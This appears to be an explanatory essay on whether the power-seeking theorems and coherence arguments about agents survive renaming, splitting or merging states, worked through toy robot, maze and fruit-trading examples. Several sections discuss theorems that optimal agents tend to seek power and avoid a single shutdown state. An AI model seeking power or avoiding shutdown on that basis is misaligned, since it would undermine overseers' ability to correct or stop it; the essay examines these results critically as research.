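# Do conclusions about agents survive a change in how states are described?

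## States, outcomes and three ways to redescribe them

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses actions to pursue a goal. To prove something about agents in general, researchers list the situations an agent can be in, or the results it can bring about, and prove the theorem over that list. Two families of such results have drawn much of the attention. According to the power-seeking theorems, most goals favour keeping options open. According to the coherence arguments, an agent whose choices are consistent with one another acts as if it maximised the expected value of some quantity.

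A modeller chooses which situations to list as separate states. "The robot is in its dock" can be one state or a thousand, one for each arrangement of dust on the dock floor, and the robot is the same either way. So it matters whether a conclusion about agents stays true when the list changes, and what it means if it doesn't.

### A robot in a hall

The usual model of an agent and its surroundings is the Markov decision process. Panangaden, Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues (2023) give the standard definition in *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions*. The process has a set of states, each a situation specified in all the detail the model includes, and a set of actions. A transition probability T(s′ | s, a) gives the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. A reward function R assigns a number to what happens at each step, and a discount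 rate γ, at least 0 and below 1, gives later rewards less weight. "Markov" means that the chances of what comes next depend only on the present state and action.

Suppose a cleaning robot is in a Hall with doors to three rooms: a Dock, a Kitchen and a Study. In the Hall it has three actions, one for each room. Each action succeeds with probability 0.8; otherwise the robot stays in the Hall. The doors lock behind the robot, so it can't leave a room once it enters. The reward is 1 per step in the Dock, 0.6 per step in the Kitchen and 0 elsewhere, and the discount factor is γ = 0.9.

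A robot in the Dock collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which comes to 10. A robot in the Hall that keeps trying for the Dock has an expected total of V = 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × V), or about 8.78. Trying for the Kitchen yields about 5.27, and trying for the Study yields nothing. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy achieves the highest expected total. Here, an optimal policy heads for the Dock.

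Decision theorists often use a utility function instead, which assigns numbers to outcomes. An outcome can be a final result (the robot ends up in the Kitchen) or a whole history of states. The two approaches agree if the outcome is the history and its utility is the discounted sum of the rewards along it. Changing how states are described therefore also changes how outcomes are described.

### Renaming, splitting and merging

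Suppose the dock has a lamp with three settings: off, dim and bright. Splitting replaces the state Dock with Dock-off, Dock-dim and Dock-bright, giving a more detailed model with six states. Let f be the map from new states to old ones that sends these three to Dock and every other state to itself. If f is instead one-to-one and the transition probabilities don't change, the modeller has only renamed the states, for example by calling Dock "Room 1". Merging is the reverse of splitting, so the detailed model is the old one and f maps old states to new ones.

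Not every detailed model is the same world with more detail. For that, the new model has to project onto the old one, which means that the chance of moving into each group of new states must equal the old transition probability:

$$T(f(t) \mid f(s), g_s(a)) = \sum_{u:\, f(u)=f(t)} T'(u \mid s, a)$$

The left side is the old chance of getting from f(s) to f(t). The right side is the sum of the new chances of getting from s to each state in t's group. The map g_s translates new actions into old ones, and it may depend on the state. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) uses walking to illustrate why. "Advance the free leg" means moving the right leg when the left foot is planted, and the left leg when the right foot is planted.

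The lamp can satisfy the condition in more than one way. Chance might set it, so that the single docking action leads to Dock-off with probability 0.4, Dock-dim with 0.3 and Dock-bright with 0.1, which add up to the old 0.8. Or the robot might have a switch, giving it three docking actions that each reach a different lamp setting with probability 0.8; g_s maps all three to "dock". But suppose the latch is weak when the lamp is off, and the robot rolls back into the Hall one step in ten. The chance of staying in the dock from Dock-off is then 0.9, whereas it was 1 in the old model. This is a different account of the robot, so no result about redescription applies to it.

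Rosas traces the idea to John Kemeny and Laurie Snell, who asked in 1960 when one can lump together states of a random process and still have a process whose next state depends only on its present state. In 2001, Ravindran and Barto extended the idea to include actions and rewards. They called their version an MDP homomorphism, a map between decision processes that preserves transitions and rewards.

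### A goal that is carried over

Carrying a goal over means giving each part of a split state the value that the whole had. In symbols, R′(s) = R(f(s)), so the robot gets a reward of 1 in the dock whatever state the lamp is in. If the new model projects onto the old one and the reward is carried over, both models have the same optimal values and optimal behaviour.

The proof is by induction on the number of future steps that count. When none count, only the present reward matters, and the two models agree on that by construction. Suppose they agree when m − 1 future steps count. The best achievable total is then the same from every state within a group, so it factors out of the sum over that group. The remaining sum is the total probability of moving into the group, which equals the old transition probability by the projection condition. So the models also agree for m steps and, as m grows,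 for the whole future. Ravindran and Barto proved this for finite models. Panangaden and colleagues extended it to continuous states and actions, where a change of variables in an integral replaces the regrouping of the sum.

An optimal policy of the old model also lifts to the new one. In each part of an old state, the lifted policy acts as the old policy did in the whole state. Where several new actions translate to one old action, the old action's probability can be divided among them in any way. Ravindran and Barto divide it evenly only to make the lifted policy unique. A robot with the detailed description and a switch can do things that the coarse description could not express, such as docking only when the lamp is dim. It gains no extra reward by doing them, because the reward is the same at every lamp setting.

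When utilities are assigned to outcomes, splitting an outcome into parts does not change any expected utility. The probabilities of the parts add up to the probability of the original outcome, and each part has the same utility as the original.

### Goals that merging makes impossible to state

Merging states has stricter requirements. It produces a smaller decision process only if, for each action, the states in a group have equal rewards and equal chances of moving into each group. Rosas calls such states bisimilar. If the chances differ, the merged state has no single transition probability. With the weak latch, for example, the chance of rolling out depends on a lamp that the merged model no longer includes.

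If two states differ only in their rewards, merging them keeps the transitions well defined but loses the goal. Suppose the Dock and the Study are merged into one state, Room. The robot reaches Room with probability 0.8 by either action and stays there. But the goal assigned a reward of 1 to the Dock and 0 to the Study, and no reward function over the merged states can express that difference. If a modeller gives Room the average, 0.5, the Kitchen becomes the best state in the model, at 0.6, and a robot that follows the model gets 5.27 instead of 8.78.

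David Abel's thesis, *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), covers this trap in general. Merging states that have the same rewards and transitions preserves the optimal policy, and so does merging states that have the same value under every policy. Merging states merely because the optimal policy takes the same action in each does not always preserve it. (In the Dock and the Study every action is as good as any other, so the optimal policy can easily be the same in both. The trouble comes earlier, in the Hall.)

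This problem is common. A reward function over the robot's four states is a list of four numbers, and it can be carried over to the merged description only if the Dock and the Study have the same number. If the numbers are drawn independently from a continuous range, the probability of that is zero.

Sometimes the state description has, in effect, already merged situations that a goal needs to distinguish. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) looked for tasks that no reward function over the given states, or over states and actions, can capture. One is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position, which does not record the previous move. If each position is split into separate states by the direction of the last move, a reward of 1 for repeating that direction expresses the task.

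Their other example has two states and two actions, and the task is to use each action in exactly one state. Two policies do this. If a reward makes both of them optimal, then both actions are optimal in both states, so the policies that use one action everywhere are optimal too. Abel and colleagues also drew sets of acceptable policies at random, 200 for each setting of a small environment. In nearly all settings, no reward function could express at least one of the sets.

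### One goal, or most goals

So far the goal has stayed fixed while the description of the states changed. But many of the claims people care about concern what most goals favour, and those goals are functions on the states.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define "most" precisely. They fix an environment without a reward function, take any reward function, and form every version that results from shuffling its values among the states. They then count how many versions favour one action and how many favour another. Across these versions, every state receives each value equally often. Similarly, a symmetric prior is a probability distribution over reward functions that stays the same when the values of any two states are swapped. In the simplest case, each state's value is drawn independently between 0 and 1.

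In the Hall, the best action is always to head for the room with the largest reward, so each room is best for a third of goals, and the claim "most goals favour going somewhere other than the dock" is true. Suppose the robot now has its lamp switch, and we recount the goals over the new states. Three of the five final states are docks, so docking is best for three fifths of goals and the claim is false.

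If chance sets the lamp instead, docking becomes less likely to be the best option. It is now worth a weighted average of three independent rewards, and an average is seldom high enough to beat both the Kitchen and the Study. With uniform draws, it does so about 28 per cent of the time, down from 33 per cent when docking has a single reward. The effect of splitting a state therefore depends on whether the agent can choose among the parts, as well as on how many there are.

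This is consistent with the theorem about carried-over goals. Every goal from the old model still favours the room it favoured before, but the population of goals has changed. A reward function on the new states is a list of six numbers, and the carried-over functions are those whose three dock numbers are equal. Under independent draws, this has probability zero, so the theorem does not constrain the recount.

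A modeller could also carry the prior over by drawing a single number for the dock and copying it to all three lamp settings. Docking then stays best for a third of goals. But the copied prior is not symmetric over the new states, because Dock-dim always gets the same number as Dock-bright and the Kitchen almost never does. A modeller who wants a symmetric prior therefore still has to choose a description, since the prior has to be symmetric over some particular set of states.

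Probability theory has long had the same difficulty. Halpern and Koller's *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference* gives the example of estimating the probability that an object is colourful when we know nothing about it. If "colourful" is the only property in the language, symmetry suggests a probability of 1/2. If the language instead has "red", "blue" and "green", and colourful means having at least one of them, then seven of the eight combinations are colourful and the probability is 7/8.

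### The test

In cases like this, measurement theory calls a statement about measurements meaningful if its truth does not change under any admissible change of scale. *Ordinal vs. Ratio Revisited Again* quotes this criterion from Roberts, who traces it to work by Suppes in 1959. "Today is warmer than yesterday" meets the criterion, but "today is twice as warm as yesterday" does not, because 20 and 10 degrees Celsius are 68 and 50 degrees Fahrenheit.

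Applying the criterion to agents requires a claim, an instruction either to carry the claim's goals over or to count them again, and a class of redescriptions, each a map f that satisfies the projection condition. The claim passes, relative to that class, if it has the same truth value in any two models connected by a redescription from the class.

Renaming states preserves both kinds of claim, since a symmetric prior does not depend on labels. Splitting states preserves a claim about which behaviour is optimal for one carried-over goal, by the induction above. It does not always preserve a claim about most goals, as the lamp switch shows. Merging states can leave even the claim about one goal neither true nor false, because the new model may have no way to state the goal.

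How much it matters that a claim fails under redescription depends on which redescriptions are allowed. Halpern and Koller call a redescription faithful if it preserves which events include which others, so that it adds no information. Splitting the dock by its lamp is faithful. They find that almost no useful method of probabilistic inference gives the same answers under every faithful redescription. From purely factual premises, a method that does can show only that an event is certain, that it is impossible, or that its probability lies somewhere between 0 and 1. It does not even allow a default assumption that two unrelated facts are independent. Halpern and Koller infer that the choice of language carries information, and they propose requiring invariance only under a narrower class of redescriptions, which allows replacing "colourful" with "red or blue or green" but not "red" with "sparrow".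 A claim about most goals that does not hold under every splitting might still hold under the appropriate ones, if someone can say which those are.

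## The power-seeking theorems and the number of states

The robot's lamp switch made a true claim about most goals false. The theorems of Turner and colleagues are also claims about most goals, with proofs that cover many environments at once. An example slightly larger than the hall shows how the theorems work and how splitting states affects them.

An agent starts in state 1. It can go right to state 2 or down to state 3, which is absorbing, meaning the agent can never leave it. From state 2 it can move to state 4, which is also absorbing, or to state 5, from which it can reach two more absorbing states, 6 and 7. Every action succeeds. The agent therefore has a choice of three final states if it goes right, but only one if it goes down.

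### What an agent can reach

Turner and colleagues summarise a policy by how often it visits each state, giving a visit t steps in the future a weight of γ^t. The result is the policy's discounted visit distribution:

$$\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{e}_{s_t}\right]$$

π is the policy, s is the starting state, and e with subscript s_t is a list with a 1 for the state the agent occupies at time t and a 0 for every other state. The sum is a list with one number per state. With γ = 0.9, going down gives 1 visit to state 1 and 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 visits to state 3. Going right and then to state 4 gives 1 visit to state 1, 0.9 to state 2 and 8.1 to state 4. The numbers in each list always add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here.

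A policy's value is the sum, over all states, of its discounted visits to each state times that state's reward. Two policies with the same visit distribution therefore have the same value under every reward function, so the set F(s) of all visit distributions available from s lists the agent's options there. This set does not depend on the reward function. In the example, F(1) has four members, F(2) has three and F(3) has one.

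Some options are never the single best. If an agent can stay in either of two rooms or keep walking between them, walking back and forth never beats staying in the better room. Turner and colleagues call such options dominated and can ignore them in some of the comparisons below.

### POWER

One tradition in philosophy treats power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. The optimal value V*(s) measures how well an agent in state s can do under one reward function, so its average over many reward functions is a natural measure of power. Turner and colleagues adjust this average by subtracting R(s), because the agent has no control over the state it already occupies. They also multiply by (1 − γ)/γ, because discounted totals grow without limit as γ approaches 1. The weights on future steps, γ + γ² + …, add up to γ/(1 − γ), so this factor turns the total into a weighted average of the rewards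 at those steps.

$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

Suppose that under the distribution D, each state's reward is independent and uniform between 0 and 1. State 3 has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw. When γ is close to 1, almost all of an agent's reward comes from its final state, and an agent in state 2 can pick the best of three final states. The average maximum of n uniform draws is n/(n + 1), so state 2 has a POWER of 3/4. State 5 has 2/3 and state 1 has 4/5. One action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER, so going right seeks more POWER than going down.

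All these numbers depend on D. If D puts all its weight on the reward function that gives 1 to state 3 and 0 to everything else, state 3 has a POWER of 1 and state 2 has a POWER of 0. Claiming that state 2 has more POWER in general requires a way to survey the possible distributions.

### The orbit of a goal

The survey uses all the versions of a reward function that can be made by shuffling which states get which rewards. Turner and colleagues call this set the function's orbit. The reward function that gives 1 to state 3 and 0 elsewhere has an orbit of seven members, one for each state that could get the 1. A distribution over reward functions also has an orbit, made by the same shuffling.

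An inequality such as "s has at least as much POWER as s′" holds for most distributions if, in every orbit, the members that give s more POWER are at least as numerous as those that give s′ more. Ties count for neither side. This "most" is weaker than the everyday word, since an even split satisfies it. To show that the members giving s more POWER outnumber the others in some orbits, Turner and colleagues prove separately that the reverse inequality does not hold for most distributions.

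Shuffling leaves a symmetric prior unchanged, so its orbit has one member and "for most distributions" reduces to a single comparison under that prior. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives the usual reason for using such a prior. Someone who knows nothing about an agent's final goals has no reason to think it favours one outcome over another, and so should treat all rearrangements of a utility assignment as equally likely.

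### A copy of one set of options inside another

Computing optimal policies for every reward function is infeasible, so the theorems compare the structure of the option sets F(s) and F(s′). F(s) contains a copy of F(s′) if swapping some pairs of states, and leaving the rest alone, turns every option in F(s′) into an option in F(s).

The case study in the 2021 paper has a left and a right region, each with a lower and an upper corner. An agent can walk between the two corners of a region, and it can stay in either corner on the right but only in the lower one on the left. From the lower left corner, it has two options, which are to stay or to go back and forth. From the lower right corner, it has both of those options and a third, which is to move to the upper corner and stay there. Swapping each left corner with its right counterpart turns the two left options into two of the three right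 ones. With uniform rewards and γ = 0.9, the lower left corner has a POWER of about 0.59 and the lower right corner has 0.67.

According to the theorem on POWER, if F(s) contains a copy of the undominated options in F(s′), then s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most distributions, at every discount rate. The proof pairs each reward function that favours the left with one that favours the right. If a reward function makes the left more valuable, for example by assigning 1 to both left corners and 0 elsewhere, swapping the rewards of the left and right corners makes the right more valuable, because an agent there can do everything that it could previously do on the left. Different reward functions stay different after the swap, so no two share a partner.

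The pairing doesn't work in the other direction, because the right can have more POWER both before and after the swap. Suppose the reward is 1 in the upper right corner, 0.6 in the lower left corner and 0 everywhere else. An agent in the lower right corner can move up and collect 1 per step, while an agent in the lower left collects 0.6. After the swap, the lower right corner is worth 0.6 and the upper left corner is worth 1, but an agent on the left can be in the upper left corner only every second step, so it averages about 0.5.

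The theorem on optimal actions applies the same test to the options an agent has after each of two actions, a and a′. Suppose the options after a contain a copy of the options after a′, and the agent can reach the states beyond them only by taking one of these two actions. Then, in every orbit, a is optimal for at least as many members as a′ is, again at every discount rate.

Requiring an exact copy is a strong condition. In the seven-state example, state 2 does not contain a copy of state 3, because an agent in state 2 has to spend a step in a place where it can't stay. For such cases, Turner and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for agents that maximise average reward per step, which corresponds to γ = 1. Only the long-run pattern of visits matters to these agents. Going down offers one long-run pattern and going right offers three. Swapping states 3 and 4 turns the single pattern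 into one of the three, so going right tends to be optimal.

According to one corollary, if an agent can choose among three or more states to settle in, then for any one of those states, most reward functions favour settling in a different one. Models often represent shutdown as a single absorbing state, and Turner and colleagues conclude that agents maximising average reward tend to avoid it. In their example from the video game Pac-Man, the player is about to run into a ghost on the left. Going left leads to one "game over" state, while other directions lead to thousands of other long-run patterns. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive for now, though few of them resemble the game's own score.

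### When the route to more power is a detour

The state that agents with most goals head for may not be the one with the most POWER. An early account of the work encouraged readers to merge the two theorems and conclude that it always is, and *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* corrects this with an example. A student can go to college, which leads to either of two careers, or to a trade school, which leads to a third. Trade school graduates can still go to college afterwards, so trade school keeps all three careers open, while college keeps only two. But if each career is equally likely to be the best one, going straight to college is optimal for two thirds of goals.

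For an environment with this structure, uniform rewards and γ = 1, Turner and colleagues calculate a POWER of 3/4 for the state with more options and 2/3 for the other. Yet the action leading to the state with higher POWER is optimal with a probability of only 1/3. The two measures can disagree because POWER averages how much reward an agent can get, while the probability that an action is optimal depends only on how often it yields the most reward. They can also respond differently when a modeller splits a state, as the seven-state example will show.

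### Agents that do not optimise

Trained systems seldom find optimal policies. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli showed that the counting argument does not depend on optimality. They replaced the reward function with any parameter θ that a decision procedure takes as input, and replaced the optimal policy with the probability that the procedure brings about an outcome in a given set.

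A procedure is retargetable from a set A to a set B if some fixed permutation turns every parameter setting θ that makes A more likely than B into one that makes B more likely than A. The pairing argument then works as before, and in every orbit at least as many settings favour B as favour A. Unlike the 2021 theorems, this result can also include a multiplier. If n permutations do this without ever producing the same setting twice, at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A.

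In a simplified Pac-Man with three endings (death by ghost, a cherry or an apple), there are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to the endings. Death has the highest utility in two of these assignments and a fruit does in the other four, so an agent that maximises utility survives in twice as many as it dies in. A procedure that ignores utilities and picks an ending at random also counts as retargetable from death to fruit, as does one that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1. A procedure that always chooses death doesn't count as retargetable.

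Turner and Tadepalli then consider *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. The player has five actions at the start. Suppose the player will die unless it climbs down the ladder. If θ assigns rewards to first actions, at least four times as many settings favour the other four actions as favour "down". If θ assigns rewards to what is on the screen at the end, most settings favour staying alive, and so favour "down". The tendency reverses when θ assigns rewards to something different, even though the game and the first move are the same.

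The strength of a tendency also depends on how outcomes are counted. When θ gives a separate reward to each possible screen after 1,000 steps, the multiplier for leaving the first room is the number of screens that require leaving divided by the number that don't, rounded down. It is large partly because leaving allows more combinations of score and inventory, all of which appear on the screen. Turner and Tadepalli also consider a reward that depends only on a weight for each of four kinds of item. They argue that swapping the weights of the key and the sword can make a capable training algorithm produce an agent that leaves the room. This swap guarantees only that at least as many weight settings lead out of the room as keep the agent in it.

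Capability also matters. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never learns to leave the first room, so changing the weights cannot send it to other rooms. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable and will therefore show these tendencies more strongly.

### Renaming leaves the count alone

If a modeller renames the seven states, the options stay the same apart from the names. If a swap φ matched one set of options to part of another in the old model, then undoing the renaming, applying φ and renaming again matches the corresponding sets in the new model, and this combined map is still a swap of pairs. Each orbit already contains every rearrangement of its values, so renaming maps the orbit one to one onto itself and leaves the tally unchanged.

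The proof uses only the number of states and the arrows between them, so the states' names don't affect these results. If a modeller labels state 4 "shutdown" and state 3 "survival", the theorem still implies a tendency to go right.

### Splitting and merging the final states

If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution and γ approaches 1, the rewards the agent collects on the way become negligible, so it heads for the absorbing state with the highest reward. Each of the four absorbing states is equally likely to be the best, and three lie to the right, so going right is optimal with probability 3/4.

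Split state 3 into k absorbing states and give the agent a separate action for each, as the lamp switch did for the dock. The new model projects onto the old one, with all k actions translating to "down". There are now 3 + k absorbing states, and the probability that going right is optimal is

$$\frac{3}{3+k}$$

The probability is 1/2 when k = 3 and about three in a million when k is a million. Merging the three right-hand states of the original model into one also gives a probability of 1/2. The transitions remain well defined because an agent in any of those states stays there.

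| Final states below | Final states to the right | Probability that going right is optimal, with goals recounted | Share of the original goals favouring right, with goals carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 | about 0.000003 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 1, after merging | 1/2 | the merged model can express almost none of them |

The last column stays the same under splitting because no agent changes its behaviour. For example, suppose an agent has a reward of 0.9 in state 3, 0.4 in state 4, 0.7 in state 6, 0.2 in state 7 and 0 elsewhere. With γ close to 1, it goes down, and it still does so after state 3 is split into a million states worth 0.9 each. A second agent, with the values of states 3 and 6 exchanged, goes right to state 6. It still goes right after the split, although a million states worth 0.7 now lie in the other direction. The induction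 proof for carried-over goals shows that splitting also leaves behaviour unchanged for every other reward function on the original states.

Splitting a state changes the population of goals, as it did in the hall. The reward function that gives 1 to state 3 and 0 elsewhere has an original orbit of seven members. When only long-run reward counts, three of them favour going right, one favours going down and three favour neither. If state 3 is split into three states that each keep the reward of 1, three of the nine states have a 1, and the new orbit has 84 members, of which 19 favour right, 19 favour down and 46 favour neither. The carried-over function is one of the 84 and still favours going down. Most of the others assign different rewards to situations that the original model treated as one.

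Merging loses most individual goals, as it did with the Dock and the Study. Only the goals that give all three right-hand states the same number carry over.

Suppose chance picks among the million lower states, as it could set the lamp. Going down is then worth the average of a million rewards, which is very close to 1/2 if rewards are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. With probability 7/8, at least one of the three right-hand states has a higher reward than that, so going right is now optimal for more goals than it was originally.

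Two models that both project onto the original seven states can differ in which action seeks more POWER. If the agent chooses among k separate actions leading down, each takes it to an absorbing state with a POWER of 1/2, while going right still leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4. Going right therefore seeks more POWER than any of the ways down, even when it is optimal for only three goals in a million. If the modeller instead lets the agent move freely among the k lower states after arriving, each of them has a POWER of k/(k + 1). This exceeds 3/4 once k is greater than 3, so going down then seeks more POWER, as well as being optimal for more goals.

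### What the count can predict

The theorems remain true. Once k exceeds 3, the lower final states contain a copy of the right-hand ones, so the theorem on average reward applies with the two sides swapped, and going down tends to be optimal. Each theorem takes a list of states as given and states that if the options in that list are related in a certain way, then most reward functions on it favour a certain action.

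The result about shutdown therefore assumes that shutdown is one state and the alternatives are several. Even the Pac-Man example depends on this assumption. In Turner and colleagues' version, a "game over" state shows the final configuration of the maze, so a player who dies later can end up in many different game-over states. If a modeller merged them all into one, none of them would count in favour of surviving the next move.

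Tarsney objects that the existing theorems assume discounted sums of rewards and particular kinds of environment. His more general theory uses decision trees and arbitrary utilities over their final outcomes. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, although some pairs of options cannot be ranked by power. But his prior is symmetric over a fixed, finite set of outcomes, so splitting one of them changes what counts as a typical goal in his theory too.

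The theorems also don't give the probability that a real system has one goal rather than another. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rewards in an orbit may be more likely than others, since designers try to specify good ones. They add that rewards that don't lead to harmful power-seeking may still be hard to specify. They also say explicitly that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

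*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) makes a stronger objection based on this gap. POWER in the technical sense is a good position from which to achieve one's goals, and an agent could want that position in order to benefit humanity or to drink green tea. An agent also doesn't act on rearranged versions of its values. For example, Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we add blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do, most rearrangements of his values favour a crime, but the chance that he would have turned out a criminal hardly changes.

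Adding crimes to a list changes the tally in the same way as splitting one crime into several. Thorstad's objection is strongest when an agent's upbringing or training ties its values to what the outcomes are like. It is weaker when a designer knows little about which outcomes training will teach a system to value, which is the case Turner and colleagues have in mind. Even then, the tally gives the right odds only if training is about equally likely to attach a high value to each listed state. A million arrangements of dust on a dock floor would meet that condition only if training could make a robot care about each of them separately.

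## Coherence arguments and how finely outcomes are divided

The power-seeking theorems depend on the list of states because they count goals, whereas coherence arguments concern a single agent's preferences. Splitting a state does not change which choices best serve a given goal, as long as the goal is carried over to the new states. But the conclusion of a coherence argument can still depend on how outcomes are described, because an observer has to decide which outcomes are the same before judging whether an agent's choices conflict.

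### The expected utility theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the central result in the 1940s. It concerns lotteries, each of which gives every outcome in a fixed set O some probability. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, lists its four axioms, which restrict an agent's preferences among lotteries:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent finds at least one to be at least as good as the other.
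- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: if the agent strictly prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance p of X to the same chance of Y when the remaining probability goes to the same lottery Z in both cases.
- Continuity: if the agent strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and some other gamble between them is worse.

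An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u on the outcomes such that the agent finds X at least as good as Y exactly when

$$\sum_{o\in O} p_X(o)\,u(o)\;\ge\;\sum_{o\in O} p_Y(o)\,u(o)$$

Here p_X(o) is the probability of outcome o in lottery X. The best outcome, A, has a utility of 1, and the worst, C, has a utility of 0. For an outcome B in between, u(B) is the probability of A in the gamble between A and C that the agent finds exactly as good as B, so if that gamble gives A with probability 0.7, then u(B) = 0.7. By independence, the agent is indifferent to replacing B with this gamble inside any larger lottery. Every lottery therefore reduces to a gamble between A and C, and the agent prefers the lottery with the higher chance of A.

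The numbers summarise preferences that the agent already has. Whoever applies the theorem chooses the set O. It can contain rooms, fruit or entire histories, and the proof is the same for each.

### Selling an agent its own apple

If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no utility function can represent its preferences, because u(A) would have to be greater than itself. The money-pump argument is meant to show that such an agent would also lose money by acting on these preferences.

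Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple. It has an apple and $10, and it will pay $1 to swap any fruit for one it prefers. A trader offers it a cherry for the apple and $1, then a banana for the cherry and $1, and finally the original apple for the banana and $1. The agent accepts all three trades and has its apple back and $7. After nine trades it has the apple and $1.

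This argument also takes a set of outcomes as given. The agent has lost something only if it prefers an apple and $10 to an apple and $7 and cares about nothing else that changed along the way. In *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (Thoma 2018), an outcome is a description of everything the agent may care about in the consequences of its actions. A sure loss counts against an agent only by the standard of its own ends, so we have to decide which of its attitudes are ends before calling anything a loss.

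### Splitting fruit by what the agent gave up

Now split each outcome by the option that the agent passed over to get it. The three offers involve six outcomes, to which an observer can assign these utilities, with each dollar adding 1 more:

| Offer | If the agent accepts | If the agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Cherry for apple | cherry, apple given up: 4 | apple, cherry refused: 0 |
| Banana for cherry | banana, cherry given up: 4 | cherry, banana refused: 0 |
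| Apple for banana | apple, banana given up: 4 | banana, apple refused: 0 |

Each outcome appears in only one comparison, so the three preferences no longer form a cycle. The money pump also no longer looks like a loss. If a refusal ends the trading, an agent that refuses the first offer finishes with 10 + 0 = 10, while an agent that makes all three trades finishes with 7 + 4 = 11 and has bought something it wanted.

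Nine trades would leave the agent with 1 + 4 = 5, and an agent that foresaw all nine would refuse the first. If it accepts them anyway, the observer can divide the outcomes further, by the whole history of swaps, and count 4 for each swap, which brings the total to 1 + 36 = 37. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) removes a similar cycle by adding a time to the description of each item. A banana at time 1 is better than an apple at time 1, a carrot at time 2 better than a banana at time 2, and an apple at time 3 better than a carrot at time 3.

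Splitting does not remove the cycle by itself. If the agent still prefers any apple to any banana, any banana to any cherry and any cherry to any apple, however it came by them, then the six outcomes contain the old cycle. To avoid it, the agent has to value two identical apples differently because of what it gave up for them. Like the claims about a single goal in the hall, the verdict of incoherence therefore holds under every splitting that carries the old preferences over, but it can fail once the agent may have new preferences among the parts.

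Violations of Independence can disappear in the same way. Thoma discusses the best-known case, from the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a lottery with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Most of them also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. If u(0), u(1) and u(5) are the utilities of winning nothing, $1 million and $5 million, the first preference requires 0.11 u(1) to be greater than 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0), and the second requires it to be smaller.

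But suppose that ending up with nothing is worse for someone who has passed up a certain million. Say that outcome has a utility of −2, while ordinary nothing has 0, $1 million has 1 and $5 million has 1.2. In the first choice, the certain million is then worth 1 and the lottery 0.99. In the second, the chance of $5 million is worth 0.12 and the chance of $1 million 0.11. Both popular choices now maximise expected utility. Thoma adds that an agent could make these choices while caring only about money. That agent's values would not justify treating the two ways of ending up with nothing as different outcomes.

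### A utility function for any behaviour

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, shows that every possible policy maximizes some utility function. To construct one, let h be everything that has happened so far and a an action. Define U(h, a) as 1 if the policy would take a after h and 0 otherwise, and add up these values over time.

The utility function built from a robot's policy gives one point for each step at which the robot follows that policy. A robot whose policy is to drive into the same wall for 100 steps scores 100. Any other behaviour scores less, so the robot is a perfect utility maximiser. This holds even if chance events change its surroundings, because it still gets a point at each step.

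To show that an agent's preferences form a cycle, an observer has to see the same outcome in more than one choice, as the apple appears both in the choice against the banana and in the choice against the cherry. But an entire history, actions included, can come about in only one way. Any two histories diverge at a single moment, so an agent chooses between them at most once. The observer can then rank the chosen history higher, and no later choice will contradict that ranking. Shah notes that in a world without chance, the axioms about probabilities impose no constraints, and only transitivity remains.

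When outcomes are divided this finely, the theorem still rules out cyclic preferences among histories, but any such cycle would include comparisons that no agent can face. For example, nobody can choose between a cherry obtained by giving up an apple and a banana obtained by giving up a cherry, because the first requires starting with an apple and the second requires starting with a cherry. So the theorem no longer rules out any behaviour. Bales points out that an observer who is free to choose the agent's beliefs can also fit any behaviour that way, even if the utilities are fixed.

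### A polite guest

An observer can make the opposite mistake by merging outcomes that an agent distinguishes. In *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, Mamou (2018) retells an example by the economist Amartya Sen. A guest picks one of two desserts and the host gets the other. The guest chooses a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but politely takes the small apple when offered the two apples.

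These choices form a cycle if the outcomes are just "big apple", "orange" and "small apple". But a simple utility function fits them all. The orange is worth 2, the small apple 1 and the big apple 3, except that a big apple is worth 0 if it leaves the host with the small one. At a market stall there is no host, so the guest would rank the fruit consistently and stop at the big apple. An observer who merges the two kinds of big apple might wrongly expect the guest to pay for circular swaps there.

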